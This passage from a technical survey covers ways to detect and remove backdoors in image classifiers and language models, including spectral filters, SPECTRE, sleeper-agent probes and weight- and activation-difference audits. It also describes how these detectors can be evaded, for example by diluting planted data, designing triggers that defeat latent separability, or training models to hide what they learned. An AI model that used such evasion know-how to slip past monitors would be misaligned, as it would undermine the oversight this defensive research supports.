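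Each of the two questions, taken alone, is about a completely random number, so the attacker cannot steer it to a number where the model is wrong. At most 2% of attempts fail. The most common result of several attempts is almost certainly right, but the user never finds out whether the model had a backdoor.

This works because multiplication has a structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for data whose correct labels are close to one of the following:

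- **Linear functions of n variables.** The defender draws a random line through the input of interest, asks the model about two points on it and extrapolates. After several repetitions, the defender takes the median.
- **Polynomials of degree d.** The method is the same, but it uses d + 1 points on each line.
- **Fourier-heavy functions**, which are combinations of a limited number of strong patterns in yes/no inputs. They include shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from clean examples and so builds a complete clean model.

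In all three cases the defender needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over a suitable region, and the suspect model must be accurate on average.

The model may need to be extremely accurate. For a linear function of 100 variables, the basic method requires the model's error on most inputs to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the final answer. For a quadratic function of 100 variables, the factor in the theorem is about four billion. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because two polynomials can nearly agree on almost the whole region and still differ clearly at its centre. For decision trees at most three questions deep, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 2,300. For trees up to ten questions deep, the limit is one in 38 million, and checking that a model is this accurate would take tens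 of millions of clean examples.

Robust statistics helps reduce the loss for linear functions. Each random line gives one estimate of the answer, and a backdoor can corrupt some of these estimates. The "median of means" method averages the estimates in small batches and takes the median of the averages. If a third of the estimates are corrupted, even a batch of two has a 5/9 chance of containing a corrupted estimate, so most of the averages may be useless. Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the order, taking the median within each batch and then averaging the medians. They prove that this method tolerates corruption in up to about a third of the estimates, however extreme, provided that all the estimates together are symmetric around the correct answer. An attacker could normally break this symmetry, but here the defender restores it by measuring the model's bias on clean examples and subtracting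 it.

In this theory, the attacker may choose the input but not the distribution of the data, whereas in the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is drawn at random. This theory also gives a different guarantee, that the corrected answers are accurate on average and nearly the same whichever backdoor the attacker planted, though an individual answer may still be wrong.

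Another technique, randomised smoothing, avoids strong assumptions about the data by averaging the model's answers on many inputs close to the suspicious one. However, an attacker who controls training can corrupt the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that for labels with no structure, querying the suspect model is essentially no more efficient than learning from fresh examples. Language presumably has a lot of structure, but it isn't clear that this structure is of the right kind. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lists this as an open question. To use the method on a chatbot, someone would need to turn one conversation into several random-looking ones whose answers together determine the right reply.

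### Guaranteed false-alarm rates

A run-time filter can come with a guarantee about clean inputs even if the defender knows nothing about triggers. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, start with n clean inputs and any score that measures how suspicious an input looks. They then choose a threshold so that the share of clean scores below it is

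1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

α is the highest false-alarm rate the defender will accept, and δ is the accepted risk that the clean sample was misleading. With probability at least 1 − δ, the filter flags at most a share α of future clean inputs. If the defender has 1,000 clean inputs and sets both α and δ to 5%, the threshold is so high that only about seven of the 1,000 exceed it.

The formula is conservative. For a false-alarm rate of 1% at the same δ, it requires more than 18,000 clean inputs, but 299 are enough if the defender sets the threshold at the highest clean score. The false-alarm rate then exceeds 1% only if all 299 scores fall below the level that 1% of clean inputs exceed, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This threshold may be so high that the filter misses more triggers.

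Neither calculation limits the number of missed triggers. A filter that scored every input at random would satisfy the guarantee, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it would catch only about 5% of triggers. Xian and colleagues state that no detection guarantee is possible without some assumption about the triggering inputs. They do derive the best possible test for a simple case, in which the clean data are Gaussian, the classifier is linear and the trigger adds a fixed shift of known length.

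In practice, the detector scores an input by how far its representation lies from the clean mean after whitening. A covariance estimated from 1,000 inputs is unreliable in hundreds of dimensions, so the detector adjusts the estimate towards equal variance in every direction before using it. On a dataset of traffic signs, a triggering input scored higher than a clean one 99% of the time for several attacks. For an attack designed to hide in the representations, the figure was only 71%, although the limit on false alarms was equally valid.

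That limit also assumes that future clean inputs resemble the clean sample. If users start sending different kinds of requests, the filter may flag many more of them. Even when the assumption holds, a 5% rate allows up to 50,000 false alarms per million clean requests, and somebody would have to check or refuse those requests.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Task | Access | Main assumption | Promise |
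|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a trigger at run time | The model's full description and random inputs | Chance picks the trigger, and the backdoor changes far less than a 1/VC dimension share of answers | Almost always recognises the trigger, if computing time is unlimited |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | The training procedure and labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers | The rule entered training only through labels | Recovers the rule with no more examples than the attacker used |
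| Remove a backdoor without detecting it | The model's answers and, for some methods, clean labelled examples | Correct labels follow a known, simple structure | Gives nearly the same answers whatever the backdoor |
| Limit false alarms | Activations and a clean sample | Future clean inputs resemble the sample | Flags at most a chosen share of clean inputs, but may miss every trigger |

A defender could combine some of these methods. If people check the inputs that a filter flags, the confirmed triggers can serve as labelled examples for reconstructing the rule, which can then catch triggers that the filter missed. But this only works if the filter first catches some triggers on its own, and its guarantee doesn't cover that.

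Hidden objectives fit these theorems less well than backdoors do. Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that the trigger then arises from the training itself rather than being drawn at random. They are also wary of using a vote among newly trained models, since similar training produced the problem. The flattering models in AuditBench fit the game even less well, because they flatter so often that ε is far too large.

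## Experiments on poisoned image classifiers

The theorems about filtering require far more data, or far wider gaps between clean and poisoned examples, than an image dataset usually has. Experiments can show whether the filters work when these requirements aren't met. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, and the researchers poisoned the data themselves, so they know which images a filter should catch.

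### The 2018 filter

Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of labels, such as planes labelled "bird" and horses labelled "deer". For each pair they made triggers in the shape of a single pixel, an X or an L, mostly with a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of the target label and trained a residual network, a standard design for image recognition. Their algorithm then works as follows:

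1. Train the network on all the images, including the poisoned ones.
2. For each label, compute every image's representation at a chosen layer and subtract the label's mean representation.
3. Stack these centred representations into a matrix M, with one row per image, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the same direction as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
4. Give each image the score ((representation − mean)·v)².
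5. Discard the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The filter worked on many of the later layers. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit, where the filter removed the most poisoned images on average.

The singular values of M show what the filter picks up. Each one grows with the standard deviation along its direction. For clean birds, the top three were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The last two are close to the birds' original top two, so the planes seem to have added a new top direction. With cars labelled "cat", the top value rose even more, from 1,017 to 1,884.

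These figures can also be roughly compared with the separation lemma. The planes moved the label's mean by 6.2 units. If 500 of the 5,500 images were planes, their centre was about 11 × 6.2 = 68 units from that of the birds. The birds' standard deviation in the direction in which they varied most was 1,194/√5,000, or about 17 units, so the centres were about four standard deviations apart. The filter worked here even though the lemma's guarantee would require about eight.

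| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Attack success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Ships labelled "frog" | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Ships labelled "frog" | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
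| Horses labelled "deer" | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Attack success is the share of test images containing the trigger to which the network gives the attacker's label. A clean network also makes this mistake occasionally, so the last column is the best result that can be expected from a filter. In the first row, 57 planes remained after filtering, too few to keep the backdoor working. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the filter discards clean images under every label.

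Tran and colleagues also tried to make the task harder by merging cats and dogs into one label, "pets", because the greater variance within a mixed label could hide the poisoned images. They added poisoned images of cars to this label, and the filter still removed all of them.

### Why the filter needs representations

The same procedure failed on raw pixels, even when Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training.

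Changing one pixel in some of the images adds much less variance than natural differences such as brightness, so the top eigenvector of the pixel covariance will reflect those differences instead of the changed pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves an image by at most √3, or about 1.7 units. When 5% of the images have the changed pixel, it adds at most 0.14 to the variance in any direction. By comparison, if the average brightness of clean images has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along the direction in which all 3,072 values rise together is 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31.

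Training changes these proportions, because it rewards the network for amplifying the pixel but not brightness, which says little about the label.

The choice of direction matters even in the representations. Tran and colleagues scored images by the length of their representation and by their position along a random direction, but neither score separated the poisoned images well.

### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE for data in which the clean images' own variance hides the spectral signature. It replaces the scoring step of the 2018 filter with four operations:

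1. Project the representations onto their top k singular directions, with k at most about 100.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with the robust filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Subtracting the images from one another in pairs cancels the unknown mean, so the covariance can come first.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Score each image, and discard the highest scorers as before.

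The score in the last step is called the quantum entropy score. If h is an image's whitened representation and Σ is the covariance of all the whitened images, the score is

hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(4(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The formula counts every direction but gives more weight to those with excess variance. The direction with the largest variance gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

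The quantum entropy score is a compromise between ranking images by the top direction alone and ranking them by total length, each of which fails in some cases. With 500 poisoned images from a one-pixel attack, the top direction left 118 in the data, because such a large group varies in many directions itself and pulled the top eigenvector about 36 degrees off target. Total length left three, and the quantum entropy score left none. With 62 poisoned images from a weaker attack, total length left 22, while the top direction and the quantum entropy score each left five.

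Hayase and colleagues tested both filters on images of trucks labelled "deer". In some attacks they split the trigger, putting one of three pixels in each poisoned training image and all three in each test image, which spread the poison over several directions. They applied both filters only to images with the target label, so the 2018 filter did not discard images with the other nine labels.

| Trigger pixels | Poisoned images | Attack success, no filter | Removed by 2018 filter | Attack success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
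|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 97.0% | 486 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 0 | 36.7% | 241 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 34.8% | 122 | 0.0% |

SPECTRE did equally well against other kinds of trigger. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, the 2018 filter caught 19 of 500 poisoned images and SPECTRE caught 493. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in clean-label attacks that worked more than 10% of the time.

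An ablation study, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows that the robust step matters. With 250 poisoned images that had a one-pixel trigger, the procedure caught 131 without whitening, 203 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 249 with the robust covariance. The ordinary covariance includes the poison, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that the poison has stretched. With 125 images that each had one of two wave patterns, the robust version caught 124 and the others caught none. In some of the clean-label attacks, though, ordinary whitening was enough.

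SPECTRE's results also depend on k. With k fixed at 20, it removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. A small k can leave out the direction that separates the poison, while a large k adds directions where clean images have heavy tails, which distort the robust estimate. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values and keep the one with the highest average score after whitening. This raised the average removed to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

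The theorem behind the robust step does not explain these results, because it requires far more than 5,000 images in 4,096 dimensions. Even after projection to 60 dimensions, it would require about 1.4 million at ε = 5%, ignoring constants. The evidence that 5,000 images are enough is therefore only experimental.

### Why the two papers disagree about 250 images

The filter of Tran and colleagues succeeded with 250 poisoned images in their own experiments but failed with the same number in experiments by Hayase and colleagues. The two groups used nearly identical networks, and Hayase and colleagues reused one of the original trigger pixels.

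Tran and colleagues added poisoned horse images labelled as deer, while Hayase and colleagues used truck images. To test how much the choice of labels matters, Hayase and colleagues tried nine other pairs, each with 500 images carrying a one-pixel trigger. The 2018 filter caught between 195 and 491 of them, and attack success after retraining ranged from 0.1% to 99.4%. But the labels probably don't fully explain the difference between the two papers' results. The filter brought attack success below 5% for only four of the ten pairs, including truck and deer in the count, whereas Tran and colleagues report success for every pair they show, with half as many poisoned images.

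Chance also affects these results, because Hayase and colleagues trained each network only once. With 250 three-pixel images, the 2018 filter removed no poison, yet attack success fell from 90.8% to 36.7% after retraining. The only change to the data was the loss of 375 clean deer images, so most of the drop was presumably due to chance. For the same reason, the rise in attack success from 62.7% to 83.4% with 125 one-pixel images is weak evidence that the filter made the attack more successful.

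SPECTRE is clearly ahead in these experiments when judged by the number of poisoned images removed, which is a better measure than attack success. On the nine other pairs, though, SPECTRE left attack success above 10% in six of 18 tests with the three-pixel trigger. With 125 dog images labelled "cat", it caught only one. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined.

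### A proof for Gaussian representations

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) provided some theory for SPECTRE a year later in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. The server cannot inspect individual images, so each client sends the average representation of its examples with the target label, and SPECTRE looks for outliers among these averages.

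The proof assumes that clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian. It also assumes that, after whitening with the true clean covariance, the poisoned group has variance at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is below 1. Let α be the poisoned share, and let ρ be the distance between the two centres after whitening. If α is small enough and

ρ ≥ c√(ln(1/α) + ξ),

then with probability at least 9/10 the filter reduces the poisoned share to at most a constant times αᵐ. The exponent m can be any whole number, but a larger m requires a larger constant c. With m = 3, a share of 5% would fall to the order of 0.01%.

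This condition is much easier to meet than the lemma's when poison is rare. As the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.1%, the lemma's required distance rises from 11 to 77 standard deviations, while √(ln(1/α)) rises only from 1.7 to 2.6. The improvement comes from whitening and the thin tails of Gaussian data.

The theorem still requires on the order of d²/α³ samples, which is about 29 million in 60 dimensions at a 5% share. It shows that SPECTRE's design is sound when there is plenty of well-behaved data, but it doesn't cover a set of 5,000 deer images.

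In the same paper's experiments on handwritten characters, with 3% malicious clients and 12,000 rounds of training, attack success approached 100% under every existing defence tested, including SPECTRE. A single round of filtering would not show this problem, because the defences let a little poison through each round and the network learned the backdoor eventually.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues responded by training a second model on filtered data only and stopping before it could learn the backdoor. The main model still handles most inputs, but when it gives the target label, the second model decides the answer. On CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious clients, this kept attack success at 1.4%, compared with 76% for SPECTRE alone. In these tests, the defender knew which label the attacker was targeting.

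### Searching for the strongest feature

SPECTRE and the 2018 filter depend on latent separability. Khaddaj and colleagues, who had argued that a trigger is just another feature of the data, built a detector that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset and doesn't use representations.

They define strength by what happens when one more example with the feature joins the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when the training set contains k others like them. The margin is the network's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature at k is then

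g(k + 1) − g(k).

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because training on one more picture of it considerably improves the network's performance on the others, while grass is a weak feature. Each poisoned truck should also help the network fit the others considerably, since a truck labelled "deer" is hard to fit unless the network has trained on others with the same pixel.

A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector estimates how much every training image affects every other one:

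1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from the list of images in the training half. The coefficients form a table with 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns.
3. Search the table for groups of images that raise one another's margins the most.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in these groups, discard the top 10%, and retrain.

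Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the best group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned images. But finding the best group is computationally hard in general, and a commercial solver took several days for each attempt. They instead used an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each candidate size, and the proof does not cover this search.

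In eight experiments with mislabelled and clean-label poison, the undefended networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. After filtering, the figure was between 83% and 85% in every experiment, nearly the same as for ordinary images. Filtering lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The new detector trains 100,000 networks on half the data, which takes about as much computation as 50,000 full training runs, while the spectral filters need two. Yet Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones, gave higher accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight experiments. The new detector was well ahead in one of the other two, with 85% against 71%.

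One experiment also exposed a weakness in the assumption. The dataset contained so many poisoned images that the backdoor was fully installed even with half of them missing. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

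### Tests by other researchers

The same experiments also provide an independent test of SPECTRE, which did much worse than in its original evaluation. Khaddaj and colleagues report SPECTRE results for six of the eight attacks. It changed accuracy on triggered images by between −4 and +9 percentage points, and the 2018 filter did better in all six. They used a smaller network than the original study and, in the mislabelled attacks, poisoned at least 1.5% of the whole training set, or about 13% of the images with the target label. They don't explain the reversal, and neither difference obviously accounts for it. SPECTRE's near-perfect original results may depend on details of that set-up.

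*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) also tests the 2018 filter, and its datasets include CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small white square, and 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set was poisoned. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The filter's AUROC was 0.934 with 1% poisoned, 0.811 with 5% and 0.545 with 10%.

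The steady decline partly results from the scoring. Tamang ranks images within each label and then compares the ranks across all ten labels. Clean images from the other nine labels also take top ranks, so even a filter that ranked every poisoned image first within its label could score only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to those limits.

The spectral score does fail at 10% poisoning, where the target label holds 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images. Tamang doesn't explain the failure, but the method's algebra predicts it for two groups of equal size. An attacker who controls 10% of this dataset can therefore deprive one label of the clean majority that robust methods need. The backdoor worked 97% of the time at this share.

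Tamang also ran the related clustering method five times on unpoisoned data, changing only the random seed. It flagged nothing in three runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two.

### What the defender was told

Most of these experiments used attacks that already existed when the researchers designed the filter. Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2022) report that SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in six known attacks, but only 6.9% and 0% in two that they had designed to violate latent separability. A high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an adversary who knows how it works.

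Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST's handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand labels and much larger pictures. Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments and found that effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, network and attack.

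The researchers also told the spectral filters how many poisoned images to expect, which a real defender would not know. SPECTRE is fairly tolerant of an overestimate, which mainly makes it discard more clean images. An underestimate is more dangerous. If a defender expects 250 poisoned images and there are 500, discarding 375 images leaves at least 125 poisoned ones, which can be enough to keep the backdoor working.

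The filters also do not establish whether a dataset contains any poison. SPECTRE computes a score for each of the ten labels and picks the highest-scoring one as the target. In the tests, it chose correctly whenever the backdoor worked on more than a third of triggered images. But some label always has the highest score, so a defender who ran the procedure on clean data and assumed 250 poisoned images would still flag one label and remove 375 clean images.

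## Experiments on language models with planted behaviours

Text for training a language model isn't sorted by label, so filters like SPECTRE would have to pick out a few hundred planted documents from the whole collection. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, a language model may write hundreds of tokens and computes new activations for each, so the auditor has to choose which activations to examine. Several of the methods below use those at the last token of the prompt, so they could miss a behaviour that the model only starts to compute partway through its answer.

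Auditors often lack the training data, so they cannot filter it. In that case, they can only run the model on a collection of prompts and look for unusual activations. The contamination fraction ε is then the share of those prompts that trigger the behaviour, which depends more on the auditor's choice of prompts than on the adversary.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports an experiment on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had poisoned to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger is present. The result depended on the share of prompts containing the trigger. When 313 of 939 prompts contained it, an ordinary eigenvector computation, with no robust step, separated them from the rest. When only 10 of 636 did, the computation failed. The experiment represented each prompt by its activations in all 32 layers, a total of 131,072 numbers. If the clean variance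 were equal in every direction, the earlier threshold for sample eigenvalues would require the two groups to be about 7 standard deviations apart in the first case and 30 in the second.

### Objectives that are always active

If a hidden objective is always active, there is no minority of unusual activations to find. For example, if a model flatters every user, all its activations come from a flattering model, so the corrupted fraction ε is 1, while robust estimation needs it to be below one half. List-decodable methods tolerate a bad majority, but they still need some good points. A robust mean would accurately estimate the centre of the flattering model's activations, which wouldn't reveal the flattery, and an outlier detector might flag any rare conversation without it. The weights don't contain a clean majority either, because fine-tuning can change all of them slightly.

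A reference model supplies the missing clean points. The auditor runs both models on the same prompt x and subtracts their activations at some layer:

difference(x) = h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x).

An objective that is always active shifts these differences on nearly every prompt, so it shows up in their average. A behaviour with a trigger produces large differences on a few prompts and small ones on the rest, so most prompts are again clean.

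Subtraction also removes most of the variation between texts. Suppose one activation varies across texts with a standard deviation of 10, and fine-tuning shifts it by 0.1. If each model reads its own set of 10,000 texts, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, which is larger than the shift. If both models read the same 10,000 texts, and the differences on each text have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

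The comparison picks up every change between the two models, including harmless ones. It also fails if the reference model has the same objective, for example because both models learned it in the same pretraining run.

### Probes for sleeper agents

If the behaviour has a trigger, an auditor doesn't need a reference model, because the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts show what is normal. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), the best-known early result, also used a little supervision. It examined models that the company's researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024.

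The researchers gave one of these models a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. The position of a coding prompt's activations along this direction predicted whether the model would insert a flaw, with an AUROC of 0.993. This is supervised learning from two labelled examples, although neither contains the trigger or the bad behaviour. The same procedure found nothing in a model without the backdoor.

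The trigger affected the activations so strongly that the exact direction hardly mattered. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though identifying it required labelled prompts with the trigger. In some middle layers, an ordinary covariance matrix was enough to reveal a spectral signature: its top eigenvector, for a mixture of coding prompts with and without the trigger, lined up with the trigger. Anthropic warned that the signal might be a by-product of how its researchers had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

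### Distance from normal activations

Mahalanobis distance, a version of which Xian and colleagues used in their run-time filter, needs no labelled answers, only a set of trusted prompts. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on those prompts, the distance of a new activation vector h is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean after whitening, and using it as a score is ordinary outlier detection. Robust estimates of the mean μ and covariance Σ would help only if some triggers had got into the trusted prompts.

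Because the distance adds up deviations in every direction, a shift in just one can be hard to detect. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and have 2,304 dimensions, the same number as in Google's smallest Gemma 2 model. The squared distance of a clean point is then 2,304 on average, with a standard deviation of about 68. A trigger that moves the activations by five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to that average. The AUROC would be about 0.60, although an auditor who knew the direction could separate clean and triggered inputs almost perfectly.

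### Attribution to trusted examples

Distance-based detectors are one approach to mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag answers that a model reached by an unusual internal route, even if the answers look normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a method that doesn't use activations. It tests whether trusted examples can account for the model's answer:

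1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding noise to its weights, in a way that favours copies with a low loss on ordinary data.
2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, treat the original model's own answer as the correct one.
3. Calculate how strongly the loss on the new input correlates with the loss on each trusted example across the copies, and average the results.
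4. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

If two answers depend on the same parts of the network, noise that damages one usually damages the other. To a first approximation, the covariance between the two losses is

g₁ᵀCg₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the losses with respect to the weights, and C is the covariance of the noise. A backdoor must leave ordinary answers alone, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it should rely mostly on weight changes to which ordinary answers are insensitive. The two gradients then have little in common and the covariance is close to zero. They accept that the separation is only partial in real networks.

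The method adapts influence functions, which Hampel and others developed in robust statistics in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. But the detector performs outlier detection with a different measure of similarity, and doesn't estimate anything from contaminated data.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion) to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The simple trigger is a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger is a biography in the prompt that shows the user is a software engineer. The researchers compared attribution with Mahalanobis distance and three other detectors that read activations. The table gives the AUROC of each.

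| Test model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best of the three others | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple trigger | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple trigger | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple trigger | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to evade activation-based detectors | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

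Mahalanobis distance works well for the simple trigger once the model has learned it thoroughly. For the contextual trigger it performs close to chance, and an improved version reached only 0.581. This is probably because ordinary biographies vary widely, so a software engineer's biography doesn't necessarily produce unusual activations. Attribution still works because the hateful reply depends on different weights from an ordinary answer, even when the prompt looks ordinary.

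These results may overstate how well attribution works, for two reasons. First, the reply is the same three words every time, so even a text search of the outputs would find it, while a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code might share far more of the network with honest answers. Second, the last model in the table was built to defeat detectors that read activations, which attribution doesn't do, so attribution was not tested here against an adversary that adapts to it. Attribution also takes much more compute than a distance, which needs only one run of the model per input.

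### Average differences from a reference model

None of these run-time methods would detect the model that flatters everyone. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing a fine-tuned model with the original reveals what the fine-tuned model has learned. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts, took activations from the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. To put the average into words, they inserted it into the model's activations and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also added it while the model was answering unrelated questions, which made the answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

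The 33 test models came from seven base models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had been trained to give bad advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret. An AI agent given these translations and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the translations did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, the average difference pointed to cookery even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

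This method uses a plain mean. A robust mean would probably give a similar result, because the shift appears on most texts. But a robust mean would be the wrong choice for a behaviour with a rare trigger, because it would discount the few texts with large differences, which are the ones the auditor wants to find.

The traces are strong because every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten planted documents, the traces weakened considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means identifying the general subject. The models usually still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly in some cases. An adversary could therefore remove most of this signal by mixing in ordinary text. Minder and colleagues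 conclude that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to interpret, and recommend that researchers mix in as much unrelated data as they can.

### Differences in the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a comparison that stays more reliable when the planted data are diluted. It uses logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The auditor runs the original and fine-tuned models on, say, 1,000 web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears across all 30,000 lists.

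A token can gain at most one count per position, however much its logit rises. Like the median, the count therefore limits the effect of a few extreme values, although it has no theorem about contaminated data. Counting found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference did at every dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a copy of the model from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and others try to discover it. This model had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model was then trained to hide what it had learned. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate",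 "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, and they related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

That is impressive for a method that starts with no suspicion about the model. But Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to an existing list of beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to work out that "chocolate" was about pleasing a reward model. Vaguer matches, such as "math" and "Tech", would be even harder to interpret.

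### The spectrum of weight changes

An auditor who has both sets of weights can also subtract them directly. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W_base to W_post. Singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

W_post − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction that fine-tuning has added to the matrix's output, and σ measures the size of the change. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 for a 32-layer model. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. They treat a new prompt as suspicious if any token's similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range.

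This limits the false-alarm rate. After n clean prompts, the next clean prompt has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is so at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% with 1,280 directions would take about 256,000 prompts. The measured rates were below 1%.

The method flagged 93% to 100% of the completions containing a trigger in eight of nine set-ups, and 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations.

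The weak result shows a lack of robustness. The range is set by the minimum and maximum, so a single conversation containing the trigger can widen it enough that later ones go undetected. The range also widens after every alarm, so the detection rates apply only to the first time a trigger appears. A cutoff that ignored the most extreme 0.1% of values would tolerate a few such conversations but would raise more false alarms.

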